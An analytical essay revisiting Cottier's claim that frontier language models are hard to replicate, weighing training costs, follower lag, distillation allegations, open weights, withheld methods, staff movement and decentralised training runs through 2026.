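With OpenAI, that makes ten developers in about a year, compared with eleven developers or partnerships that had a GPT-3-like model after 27 months. The number able to match a leading model has therefore stayed about the same, but was reached in less than half the time.

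All ten are companies with large resources. Google, Meta and Alibaba are among the world's biggest technology companies. Thinking Machines is a young startup, but former OpenAI executives founded it and it raised $2 billion in its first year, almost 60 times what AI21 Labs had when it matched GPT-3. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, paid for GLM-130B's training in 2022. Four of the ten are Chinese, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted in November 2025 that more and more Chinese companies were building leading open-weight models. Chinese companies started from further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

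The list includes no volunteer or academic groups like those that tried to reproduce GPT-3. In November 2024 a group that included Hugging Face, which had started the BLOOM project, released INTELLECT-1. It scored 100.2, about the same as LLaMA-13B and 26 points below GPT-4.

Some of the companies that caught up used surprisingly little compute. Meta, however, trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8e25 FLOP, almost twice the estimate for GPT-4. The Chinese developers used much less. Epoch estimates 5.8e24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4 about six months after Grok 4's release. A speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5e26 FLOP, about 86 times as much.

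DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest model to reconcile with Cottier's claim. It passed o1-preview a little over four months after o1-preview's release. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million, and reported that the extra training cost $294,000. Together, these costs are half of what Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final training run. By both time and the cost of final training, o1-preview was easier to match than GPT-3.

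That has been hard to repeat at the same price. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is statistically tied with GPT-5 and was released eight and a half months later, took about 9.7e24 FLOP to train. At $0.0008 to $0.0016 per petaFLOP and a utilisation of 0.4, the final run would cost roughly $20 million to $40 million. That is cheap by leading developers' standards, but it is more than GPT-3's final run cost and over ten times what Meta paid for OPT-175B's.

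### Learning from a stronger model's answers

One reason a follower may need less compute is distillation, in which a developer trains its model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The usual procedure is:

1. The developer collects questions, often mathematics or programming problems with answers that a computer can check.
2. It gives them to the teacher and saves the replies, including the intermediate reasoning if the teacher shows it.
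3. It removes replies that are wrong or hard to read.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies token by token, just as in pretraining.

The student model usually contains a lot of knowledge already, because its developer has pretrained it on ordinary text. It mainly learns from the teacher a way of working through problems. Finding that way without a teacher is expensive, because the developer has to use reinforcement learning, which means letting the model try many approaches and rewarding the ones that work.

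DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its 2025 paper on R1. It used two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared, mostly with R1.

| | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
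|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| After distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy did better on all three tests and came fairly close to its teacher, which has 20 times as many parameters. Distillation was probably also very cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, one pass over all of them would take

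6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7e20 FLOP

That is about 1/400 of GPT-3's training compute. DeepSeek made the comparison itself, the mathematics test has only 30 problems, and more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. But a gap of 26 percentage points between two copies of the same model is too large to dismiss.

DeepSeek had already paid to develop R1, the model it used as the teacher. A developer that learns from a competitor's model avoids that expense, so its own training compute understates the resources needed to produce its model. It also has to wait until the competitor gives it access. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag, but only after someone has built the stronger model.

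### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

Soon after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to do so. The same month, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation: MiniMax more than 13 million, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek more than 150,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

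DeepSeek had partly answered OpenAI in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek said in it that it had pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from other models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This reply came before Anthropic's accusation and covers only V3 and R1.

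Even if the allegations are true, nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed to the models that caught up. Outsiders can't tell from a count of exchanges how long they were, how many the developer kept, or which model it trained on them. MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly collected enough exchanges to matter, given what 800,000 examples did for Qwen2.5-32B. But the developers with more exchanges didn't consistently get higher scores. MiniMax allegedly collected by far the most, yet its best model by June 2026 scored 147.8, compared with 151.0 for Kimi K2.6 and 149.2 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

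Distillation probably accounts for part of the short lag, but the public evidence isn't enough to estimate how much. To measure its contribution properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the competitor's outputs and once without. The companies accused of distillation have little reason to publish such a test, and their accusers have an interest in attributing a competitor's success to copying.

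### Starting from released weights

A developer can also skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. DeepSeek's experiment depended on this, since Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5e24 FLOP

That is about 4,500 times the estimate for the distillation step. Alibaba had paid for nearly all of the computation, so the few thousand dollars that distillation cost is far less than the full cost of producing a strong reasoning model.

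A model made by altering another developer's released weights is not a replication, because its developer did not train it from scratch. It is also poor evidence that replication is cheap, because the cost of altering a model has little to do with the cost of training one. Its developer may not know how to pretrain a model that size, and couldn't continue for long if others stopped releasing weights.

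The distinction matters less to users, because a company that needs a model of a certain quality, or a criminal who wants one without safeguards, can start from a released model regardless of who paid to train it. Far more organisations therefore have a nearly leading model than the ten or so that can train one.

In March 2023, a small team from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities released Vicuna-13B, made by training LLaMA-13B further on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The training cost about $300, and the researchers reported that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. But Vicuna had learned to answer in ChatGPT's style without gaining most of its abilities. It scores 93.9 in Epoch's index, while the model behind ChatGPT at the time of its June 2023 update scores 113.0. Vicuna also scores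 no higher than the original LLaMA-13B, which has 99.9, though the intervals for those two overlap.

### Whether benchmark scores overstate the match

Vicuna's makers relied on a single weak test. A model is less likely to get a misleadingly high score on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks the index may still understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. This is plausibly because the developers of open-weight models put more effort into raising scores on public benchmarks. The lag can be longer than average on a private test of a specific skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind.

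The measured lag also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2 equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 is more than four points below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier.

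Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had an even more uneven profile. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Arena, a service that ranks models, placed it above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, so it had no lag on that measure.

A week later UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer, while the leading models managed it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on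 average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Hacking is only one ability, and the American models had their safeguards switched off for these tests. Still, the difference is much too large for K3 to count as their equal. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. That would make sense if a distilled model learns best what its developer thought to ask the original model about, but the tests don't show whether K3 was distilled.

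Two other errors partly offset each other. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the public record can understate their lead. AISI didn't adapt its set-up to get the best out of open models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make that lead look larger than it is.

None of the later comparisons is precise enough for Cottier's 2% threshold, which even the disappointing OPT-175B met. They support the claim that a follower roughly matches a leader from some months earlier, give or take several months. An estimated lag of four to eight months could be a year for some uses and zero for others, but for most uses it is still well below the two years or more that it took an open model to match GPT-3.

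## Whether withheld methods and scarce expertise keep rivals out

A developer with enough chips can still fail to match a leading model because it doesn't know that the approach works, or because it lacks the details of the method or people who have trained a large model before. Cottier estimated how much each of these obstacles held back developers trying to match GPT-3, mostly in months lost or compute wasted. His estimates rest on a few conversations and a lot of intuition.

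### Knowing that an approach works

According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making them larger would improve them so predictably. OpenAI had published much of the reasoning in a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, four months before GPT-3. But nobody else announced a comparable model until Naver did in May 2021.

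Cottier's guess that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months rests partly on how unexpected the model was. The average trend in training compute pointed to a model of that size in June 2022, 25 months after the real one. The largest models often used ten times the average, and allowing for that gave a date only two months after the real one. A researcher's offhand remark suggested about 12 months. Cottier weighted the three at 30%, 50% and 20%:

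0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Because the numbers differ so much, their average depends almost entirely on the weights, which he chose by judgement. The evidence that GPT-3 surprised people is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 11 months.

A company that sells a model can hardly hide that it works. Interest in GPT-3 grew most when people began posting examples from OpenAI's paid service, some time after the paper came out. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, but releasing the model showed every rival that reasoning models were worth building. DeepSeek passed o1-preview about four months later, though DeepSeek may have started earlier or had some help from distillation. No large AI company still needs convincing that scaling is worthwhile, so the barrier that mattered most for GPT-3's two richest rivals has mostly gone. That probably helps explain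 why rivals have caught up with later models faster.

### Knowing the details

In all of Cottier's case studies, the developers published their architecture, training process and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate). Cottier estimated that publishing the hyperparameters saves a replicator 8% of its total compute cost (90% interval 1% to 20%), or about $440,000 for a copy of GPT-3.

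To get there, he first estimated what share of a project's compute goes into finding good settings. His own intuition was 35%, and a researcher who had trained large models guessed 10%. He gave the researcher three times as much weight:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 16%

He then halved the result, because a replicator could have borrowed settings from other published models. So the estimate depends on one expert's intuition and a rough adjustment. Even the top of the interval is small compared with the almost ninefold difference in cost between a leading laboratory and a small team.

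His estimates of time lost or saved are similar in kind.

| What the project had or lacked | Project | Effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | saved two weeks (0 to 6 weeks), or one month (0 to 3 months) in his summary |
| No open code for training GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | lost two months (1 to 6 months) |
| No open code for training GPT-3 | OPT-175B | lost two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
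| No open text collection of sufficient size, or code to prepare one | GPT-NeoX-20B | lost four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |

Cottier inferred the effect of missing code from how long each team worked. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of whom worked far less than full-time, developed their code for more than a year, while Meta's log covers about 11 weeks. He had no similar project with open code for comparison. If the estimates are roughly right, missing code and text together delayed EleutherAI by about three months, much less than the roughly two years before an open model matched GPT-3.

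Other organisations also filled the gaps by publishing software and data. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, software for splitting a model across thousands of chips, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience used. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it had a good reason to share the software. EleutherAI published its training text, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

A new method can be worth much more than a set of hyperparameters. Suppose a leader withholds everything it discovers for a year, its methods become three times as efficient in that time, and an equally rich rival discovers nothing. The rival then needs three times the compute for the same performance. By the capability formula of Ho and colleagues, that puts it behind by

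0.168 × ln(3) ≈ 0.18 units

or about four months of progress at the frontier. If methods improve tenfold in the year, the disadvantage is about eight months. A real rival would discover something in that time, so a year of perfect secrecy should gain the leader less than this.

### What the leading developers stopped publishing

In December 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers would, on average, publish less in every following year than they did then. He expected protecting a commercial lead to matter more to them than the benefits of publishing, such as attracting researchers who want credit for their work.

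Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed his view. It described GPT-4 as a transformer that predicts the next token, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it built the dataset. The report gave no learning rate for others to reuse, as EleutherAI had reused one from the GPT-3 paper. Google's report on PaLM 2, from May 2023, also left out the model's size and architecture.

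*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's documentation has since split into system cards, launch posts and product pages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's most capable widely released model, discusses safety tests at length but describes data and training in only a few general sentences. These mention diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, but not the model's architecture, size or training compute.

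European law makes OpenAI disclose a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on the form. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion would fall in the same range. Readers cannot estimate training compute from 6 × N × D when the number of parameters, N, is secret and the number of training tokens, D, has only a lower limit.

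Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The number of chips doesn't settle the matter either. At a utilisation of 0.4, 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would do about 1e26 FLOP in a month, while the same number of chips 2.5 times as fast would do 1.5e27 FLOP in six months.

Private training data is a barrier that GPT-3's followers did not face. According to the summary, OpenAI trained Astra partly on text generated by its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, on people's use of products such as ChatGPT, and on examples it paid professionals to create. Cottier thought data was a minor obstacle because anyone could collect the same web pages, but a new rival has no earlier models or customers to draw on. It is unknown how much this private data improves Astra.

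A broader survey also suggests a decline in openness, though its scores are hard to compare across years. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training compute to policies for users. The average was 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. But the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added new companies, and much of the rise in 2024 came from companies reporting on themselves for the first time. A clearer example is AI21 Labs, which disclosed training compute of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

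Cottier's forecast about the top three has therefore held up well so far. His other forecast, at 65% confidence, was that Google would release the weights of fewer of its best language models. That has also come true, since Google has kept its leading Gemini models closed and released only the smaller Gemma models. This prediction was fairly safe because, although Google had released strong models in 2019 and 2021, it had already withheld LaMDA and PaLM by the time Cottier wrote.

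### What a reader could rebuild from the open reports

Cottier was also 70% confident that for at least five years some developer would stay no more than a year behind the best results and want to share them. He named Meta as a candidate, but since 2025 the developers doing this have mostly been Chinese companies. They publish methods as well as weights, though seldom the training text.

| Model | Architecture | Training tokens | Training text | Weights |
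|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | published | 300 billion | sources named, text withheld | withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | withheld | more than 10 trillion | kinds of source named | withheld |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | published | 14.8 trillion | withheld | published |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | published | 15.5 trillion | withheld | published |
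| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | published | about 6 trillion | published | published |

An experienced team could use DeepSeek's report on V3 to rebuild the network layer by layer and follow the same learning-rate schedule. DeepSeek also explained how it divided the work among 2,048 chips and saved time with low-precision arithmetic. The team would still have to collect its own text and write much of its own code. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model, but it withheld the training data and code. Within days, Hugging Face began a public project to reconstruct the missing parts.

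Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 shows how a competitor can use such information. Moonshot took over most of DeepSeek-V3's design but increased the number of specialised sub-networks and reduced the number of attention heads. It then published its own improvement to the method of updating the parameters, and reported that the loss never rose suddenly during the whole training run. Meta's team had lost a good deal of time to such rises when training OPT-175B.

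Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released OLMo 2 32B's training text, code and intermediate copies along with its weights. Anyone with the chips could repeat the whole run, which would take about 1.2e24 FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 6 trillion tokens) and cost roughly $2 million to $5 million at the prices and utilisation used earlier for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ai2 reported that the model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests, which put it well behind the frontier in March 2025.

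Models like this generally have the most complete recipes. Wan and colleagues gave their highest scores to IBM (95 out of 100), Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which is among the ten developers that had matched GPT-5 by September 2026. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which did match it, averaged only 30. Many of the indicators behind these scores have nothing to do with replication, so a company can score badly and still publish a usable method.

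### People who have done it before

Cottier ranked expertise second to compute among the obstacles. Running one training program across thousands of chips is a different skill from designing a network, and it is hard to learn from published papers. A researcher who had trained large models told him that universities struggle to hire engineers for this work, which doesn't fit doctoral students' training or academic incentives.

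Cottier estimated that four people with two years of experience between them could replicate GPT-3 on a $10 million compute budget, but no example supports this. He reported that only laboratories with teams of at least ten people had produced a GPT-3-like model, with BLOOM as a possible exception. He based the estimate mainly on EleutherAI, which never trained a model of that size. Sid Black thought there was a 40–50% chance that EleutherAI had the necessary talent. Cottier called that overconfident and would say only that success with enough compute was more than 20% likely, although he put it at 65% elsewhere in the study.

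Expertise also moves between companies. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI with several co-authors and helped found Anthropic in 2021. They could build such a model again without OpenAI publishing anything, and Anthropic is now among the leaders. A co-author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and two of the researchers behind Meta's LLaMA started the French company Mistral in 2023. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, after its models had fallen behind, and matched GPT-5 the following April.

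Employers can do little to stop staff from taking what they know to a competitor. California, where many language model developers are based, generally doesn't let employers forbid such moves. A departing engineer isn't allowed to take code or documents, but she still remembers which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of work.

When experienced staff move between companies, they weaken secrecy more than they lower the cost barrier. Investors gave Anthropic and Thinking Machines enormous sums partly because their founders had already built leading models, so experienced people and computing power tend to end up at the same few companies. Staff also account for a large share of the cost of developing a leading model, so the cost barrier already includes the price of scarce expertise.

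A company can also acquire expertise through practice. Z.ai paid to train GLM-130B in 2022 and matched GPT-5 less than four years later. Meta published a log of its difficulties with OPT-175B, which later teams could learn from for free. Expertise is therefore a serious obstacle for a newcomer that wants to match a leading model within months, but a much smaller one for a rich company willing to train several mediocre models first. The obstacle may shrink further if AI systems can do more of the engineering.

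### What secrecy does to the claim

A strict replica must have the original's architecture, but for GPT-4 or Astra, outsiders can check only the performance. If a rival built exactly the same network as Astra's, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it. No outsider will therefore be known to have replicated these models, even if the price of computing power falls to almost nothing. This makes the claim true by definition, so the absence of known replicas is no evidence for Cottier's argument about compute.

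Outsiders can still apply the strict test to open-weight models, because the released files show the architecture. But hardly anyone has a reason to spend millions of dollars replicating a model they can download for free.

Why replication is difficult also matters for Cottier's policy of limiting access to chips. If a secret design keeps rivals out, they can catch up when one engineer changes jobs or one follower publishes an equivalent method.

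The only way to test the argument about compute is to see whether followers match leaders, and secrecy makes that test less reliable too. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A leader's or follower's model may score well partly because its training data included the questions.

Secrecy also makes cost and lag harder to measure. Developers of closed models now publish neither the model's size nor its training compute, so the cost of the final training run is largely guesswork. The measured lag changes if a developer finishes a model but delays announcing it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Gopher's lag would be 11 months instead of seven if GPT-3 were given the earlier date and Gopher's date stayed the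 same.

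## What would have to change for the claim to fail

The cost of training leading models would have to fall by a large factor before Cottier's claim failed on cost. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cost $490 million, or 41 times as much. GPT-6 Astra may have cost more. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates $500 million to $1 billion, assuming that 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the price or the length of the run. At $1 billion, Astra would have cost 83 times as much as GPT-3.

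The table shows how long the price of today's best performance would take to fall to $12 million, at the same yearly rates as before.

| Yearly fall in price | From $490 million | From $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (better chips only) | 9.3 years | 11.1 years |
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 4.5-fold | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

These waits apply to a fixed level of performance, but the claim is about each new frontier model. If the leading developers kept spending $490 million on a run and used every saving to train a better model, the newest model would always cost 41 times as much as GPT-3 did. The claim could fail on cost only if they spent less on their best models.

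The claim has much less margin on the other measures. Rivals already match new leading models faster than they matched GPT-3. The number of developers able to match a leading model has stayed about the same since GPT-3, so a fairly small change could make it clearly larger.

### Training compute stops growing

If each new frontier model took the same amount of compute as the last, better chips would gradually make the newest training run cheaper, but better methods would not, because leading developers would use them to get a better model from the same compute. The first row of the table then applies, and the cost of the newest run would take nine to eleven years to fall to GPT-3's.

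In 2025 it looked as if the compute used to train leading models might be starting to fall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

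According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. The methods behind reasoning models made training after pretraining far more productive, but applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and training data than OpenAI had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI could not wait and used the new methods on a smaller model instead.

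More pretraining apparently still improved models. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much extra pretraining compute improves benchmark scores. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that relationship predicts. But OpenAI could get further improvements more cheaply in other ways.

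Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it probably did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100, utilisation was 0.4 and the run took 90 to 120 days, the total was

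100,000 × 2.5 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × (7.8 to 10.4 million seconds) ≈ 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double this. Astra would then have used 1.5 to four times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Compute would have grown 1.4-fold to 3.4-fold a year, well below the fivefold trend. At the bottom of the range, it would have grown no faster than chips improved, so the cost of the largest run would hardly have risen. But the length of Astra's run is a press estimate, and another developer may have trained something larger without announcing it.

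A lasting plateau looks unlikely, because the leading developers have plenty of computing power for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, about as much computation as Grok 4's entire training took. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has announced 400,000 more chips after Astra's launch.

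Technical limits could still stop training runs from growing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data becomes a serious obstacle above about 2e28 FLOP, which is 10 to 25 times the estimate for Astra. At late-2026 prices and a utilisation of 0.4, a run of that size would cost $40 billion to $80 billion. If growth stopped there, frontier models would still cost thousands of times as much to train as GPT-3.

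A smaller final run also doesn't necessarily make the project cheaper. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run of its main model got smaller in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the 2024 spending went on the final runs of released models. A plateau would therefore reduce the cost of the final run long before it reduced the cost of developing a frontier model from scratch.

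### Capability comes less from pretraining

Cottier made his claim about pretrained language models, so it could fail as worded if pretraining became a cheap part of a larger system. Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 illustrates how this might happen. In its hypothetical example, a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new reasoning methods to get the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same later training budget.

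The pretrained part would then cost less than twice as much as GPT-3's final run. DeepSeek had already spent less than that, building R1 on a pretrained model whose final run cost $5.6 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is rough and depends on the benchmark, but even half that saving would remove most of the pretrained part's extra cost over GPT-3's final run.

A rival that reproduced only the pretrained network would still need reinforcement learning, which takes compute and a large supply of tasks whose answers a program can check. It would also need enough chips to run the finished model, because reasoning models do much of their computation while answering a question.

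Reinforcement learning may not stay cheap. DeepSeek reported spending only $294,000 on R1's extra training. But according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers are increasing this kind of compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. xAI reportedly reached about that point with Grok 4. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts Grok 4's training after pretraining at roughly 1e26 FLOP and notes that performance doesn't seem to have improved much, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. If later gains are that expensive, the final run will cost as much as before, with more of the money spent on reinforcement learning.

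Ord focuses on inference, the computation a model does when it is in use. He reports that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can improve performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pretraining, although the gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. If a model needs 100 times the usual inference to reach frontier performance, chips that could have run a million copies of it can run only 10,000. Someone who copies or steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the extra inference on every task.

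A copy of the model is therefore worth less than it used to be to a company that wants to serve millions of customers. It is worth more to a criminal who needs help with a few dangerous tasks, because he can use a lot of inference on each one. Ord expects more models, including ones with less training, to become good enough for his purpose. Fewer organisations could then match a leading system for large-scale use, while more could match it for narrow misuse.

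Heavy use of the newest models is already expensive. GPT-6 Astra can split a hard problem among several copies of itself, which test different solutions at the same time. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter review by people who had early access, describes tests that used more than 20 billion tokens. At Astra's list prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 20 billion tokens would cost between $200,000 and $1 million. These prices include OpenAI's profit, so they are only a rough guide to the computation used.

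Developers can also use inference during training, by having a slow, expensive system produce examples for the next model to learn from. OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on o1's outputs. The new model's cost is then unclear, because its own training run doesn't include the computation that produced the examples. Ord adds that outsiders may know less about a developer's best system if the developer mainly uses it internally.

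### Leaders cannot use a gain in efficiency

More efficient training usually preserves the leader's advantage, but the claim could fail if a large efficiency gain helped only the followers. That could happen if a method worked for small models but not for the largest ones, or if customers stopped paying for improvements. Followers would then be trying to match a model that was no longer improving, so replication would cost less, take less time and be possible for more organisations.

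The arrival of reasoning models was a partial and temporary example. OpenAI had methods worth a tenfold saving in pretraining, but it could not yet apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. In the meantime, a developer with much less compute lost little by working with a smaller model, and DeepSeek passed o1-preview. If Astra combines the newer methods with a much larger run, as seems likely, OpenAI needed about two years from o1-preview to use those methods more fully. Such delays would have to last longer, or recur often, for a follower to remove a 40-fold difference in cost.

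Some signs suggest that customers are becoming less willing to pay for the best model. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% at the beginning of September. Astra costs eight times as much as Meta's Muse Spark per token read and almost 12 times as much per token written. Meta's personal assistant reportedly works well without a frontier model, though it has fewer than a million daily users.

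One month's fall is weak evidence, especially since this share has risen and fallen before. A smaller share of a growing market can still be more money. Ramp's chief economist says the competition came from other American models rather than Chinese or open-weight ones, so some of the lost spending probably went to other large developers.

Cheap alternatives can also lead the top companies to spend more on training. Epoch AI points out that a company can hardly keep its advantage at a fixed level of capability when open models reach that level in less than a year, so it has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. The claim would fail only if the leading companies stopped trying to improve their models and relied on better services instead, and their spending on compute doesn't suggest that they have.

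### Training spreads over many distant computers

A frontier training run normally needs thousands of chips close together, because they exchange updates after every step. If people could instead pool ordinary computers over the internet, groups without a data centre could train large models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this "decentralised" training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They use "distributed" for training in which a single developer spreads a run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

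The main difficulty is the speed of the connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods exchange far less data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest example, which works as follows:

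1. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps without contacting the others.
2. It works out how its parameters have changed, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, and rounds them to two bits. It saves what it leaves out for later rounds.
3. It uploads the result, which is more than 146 times smaller than the full set of changes.
4. A checking program tests whether the uploads make the model better at predicting sample text, and selects the most useful ones.
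5. Every participant downloads the selected changes, averages them and updates its copy.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain network rewarded useful work. The finished model has 72 billion parameters and saw about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8e23 FLOP

That is about one and a half times GPT-3's training compute, whereas EleutherAI, using borrowed chips, reached less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute in 2022. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, but it scored about four points lower than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests of common sense. So an open group can now train a model on GPT-3's scale, almost six years after OpenAI did.

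Each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, though, so the group was not made up of hobbyists. Clark counts only about 20 participants in *ImportAI 449*. *Agora* (2026), from the startup Pluralis Research, describes a run closer to the original idea, which used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and split the model between them so that nobody had to hold all of it. In 40 days it trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with 63% of the efficiency of a normal cluster. That comes to about 2.6e22 FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-3's training compute.

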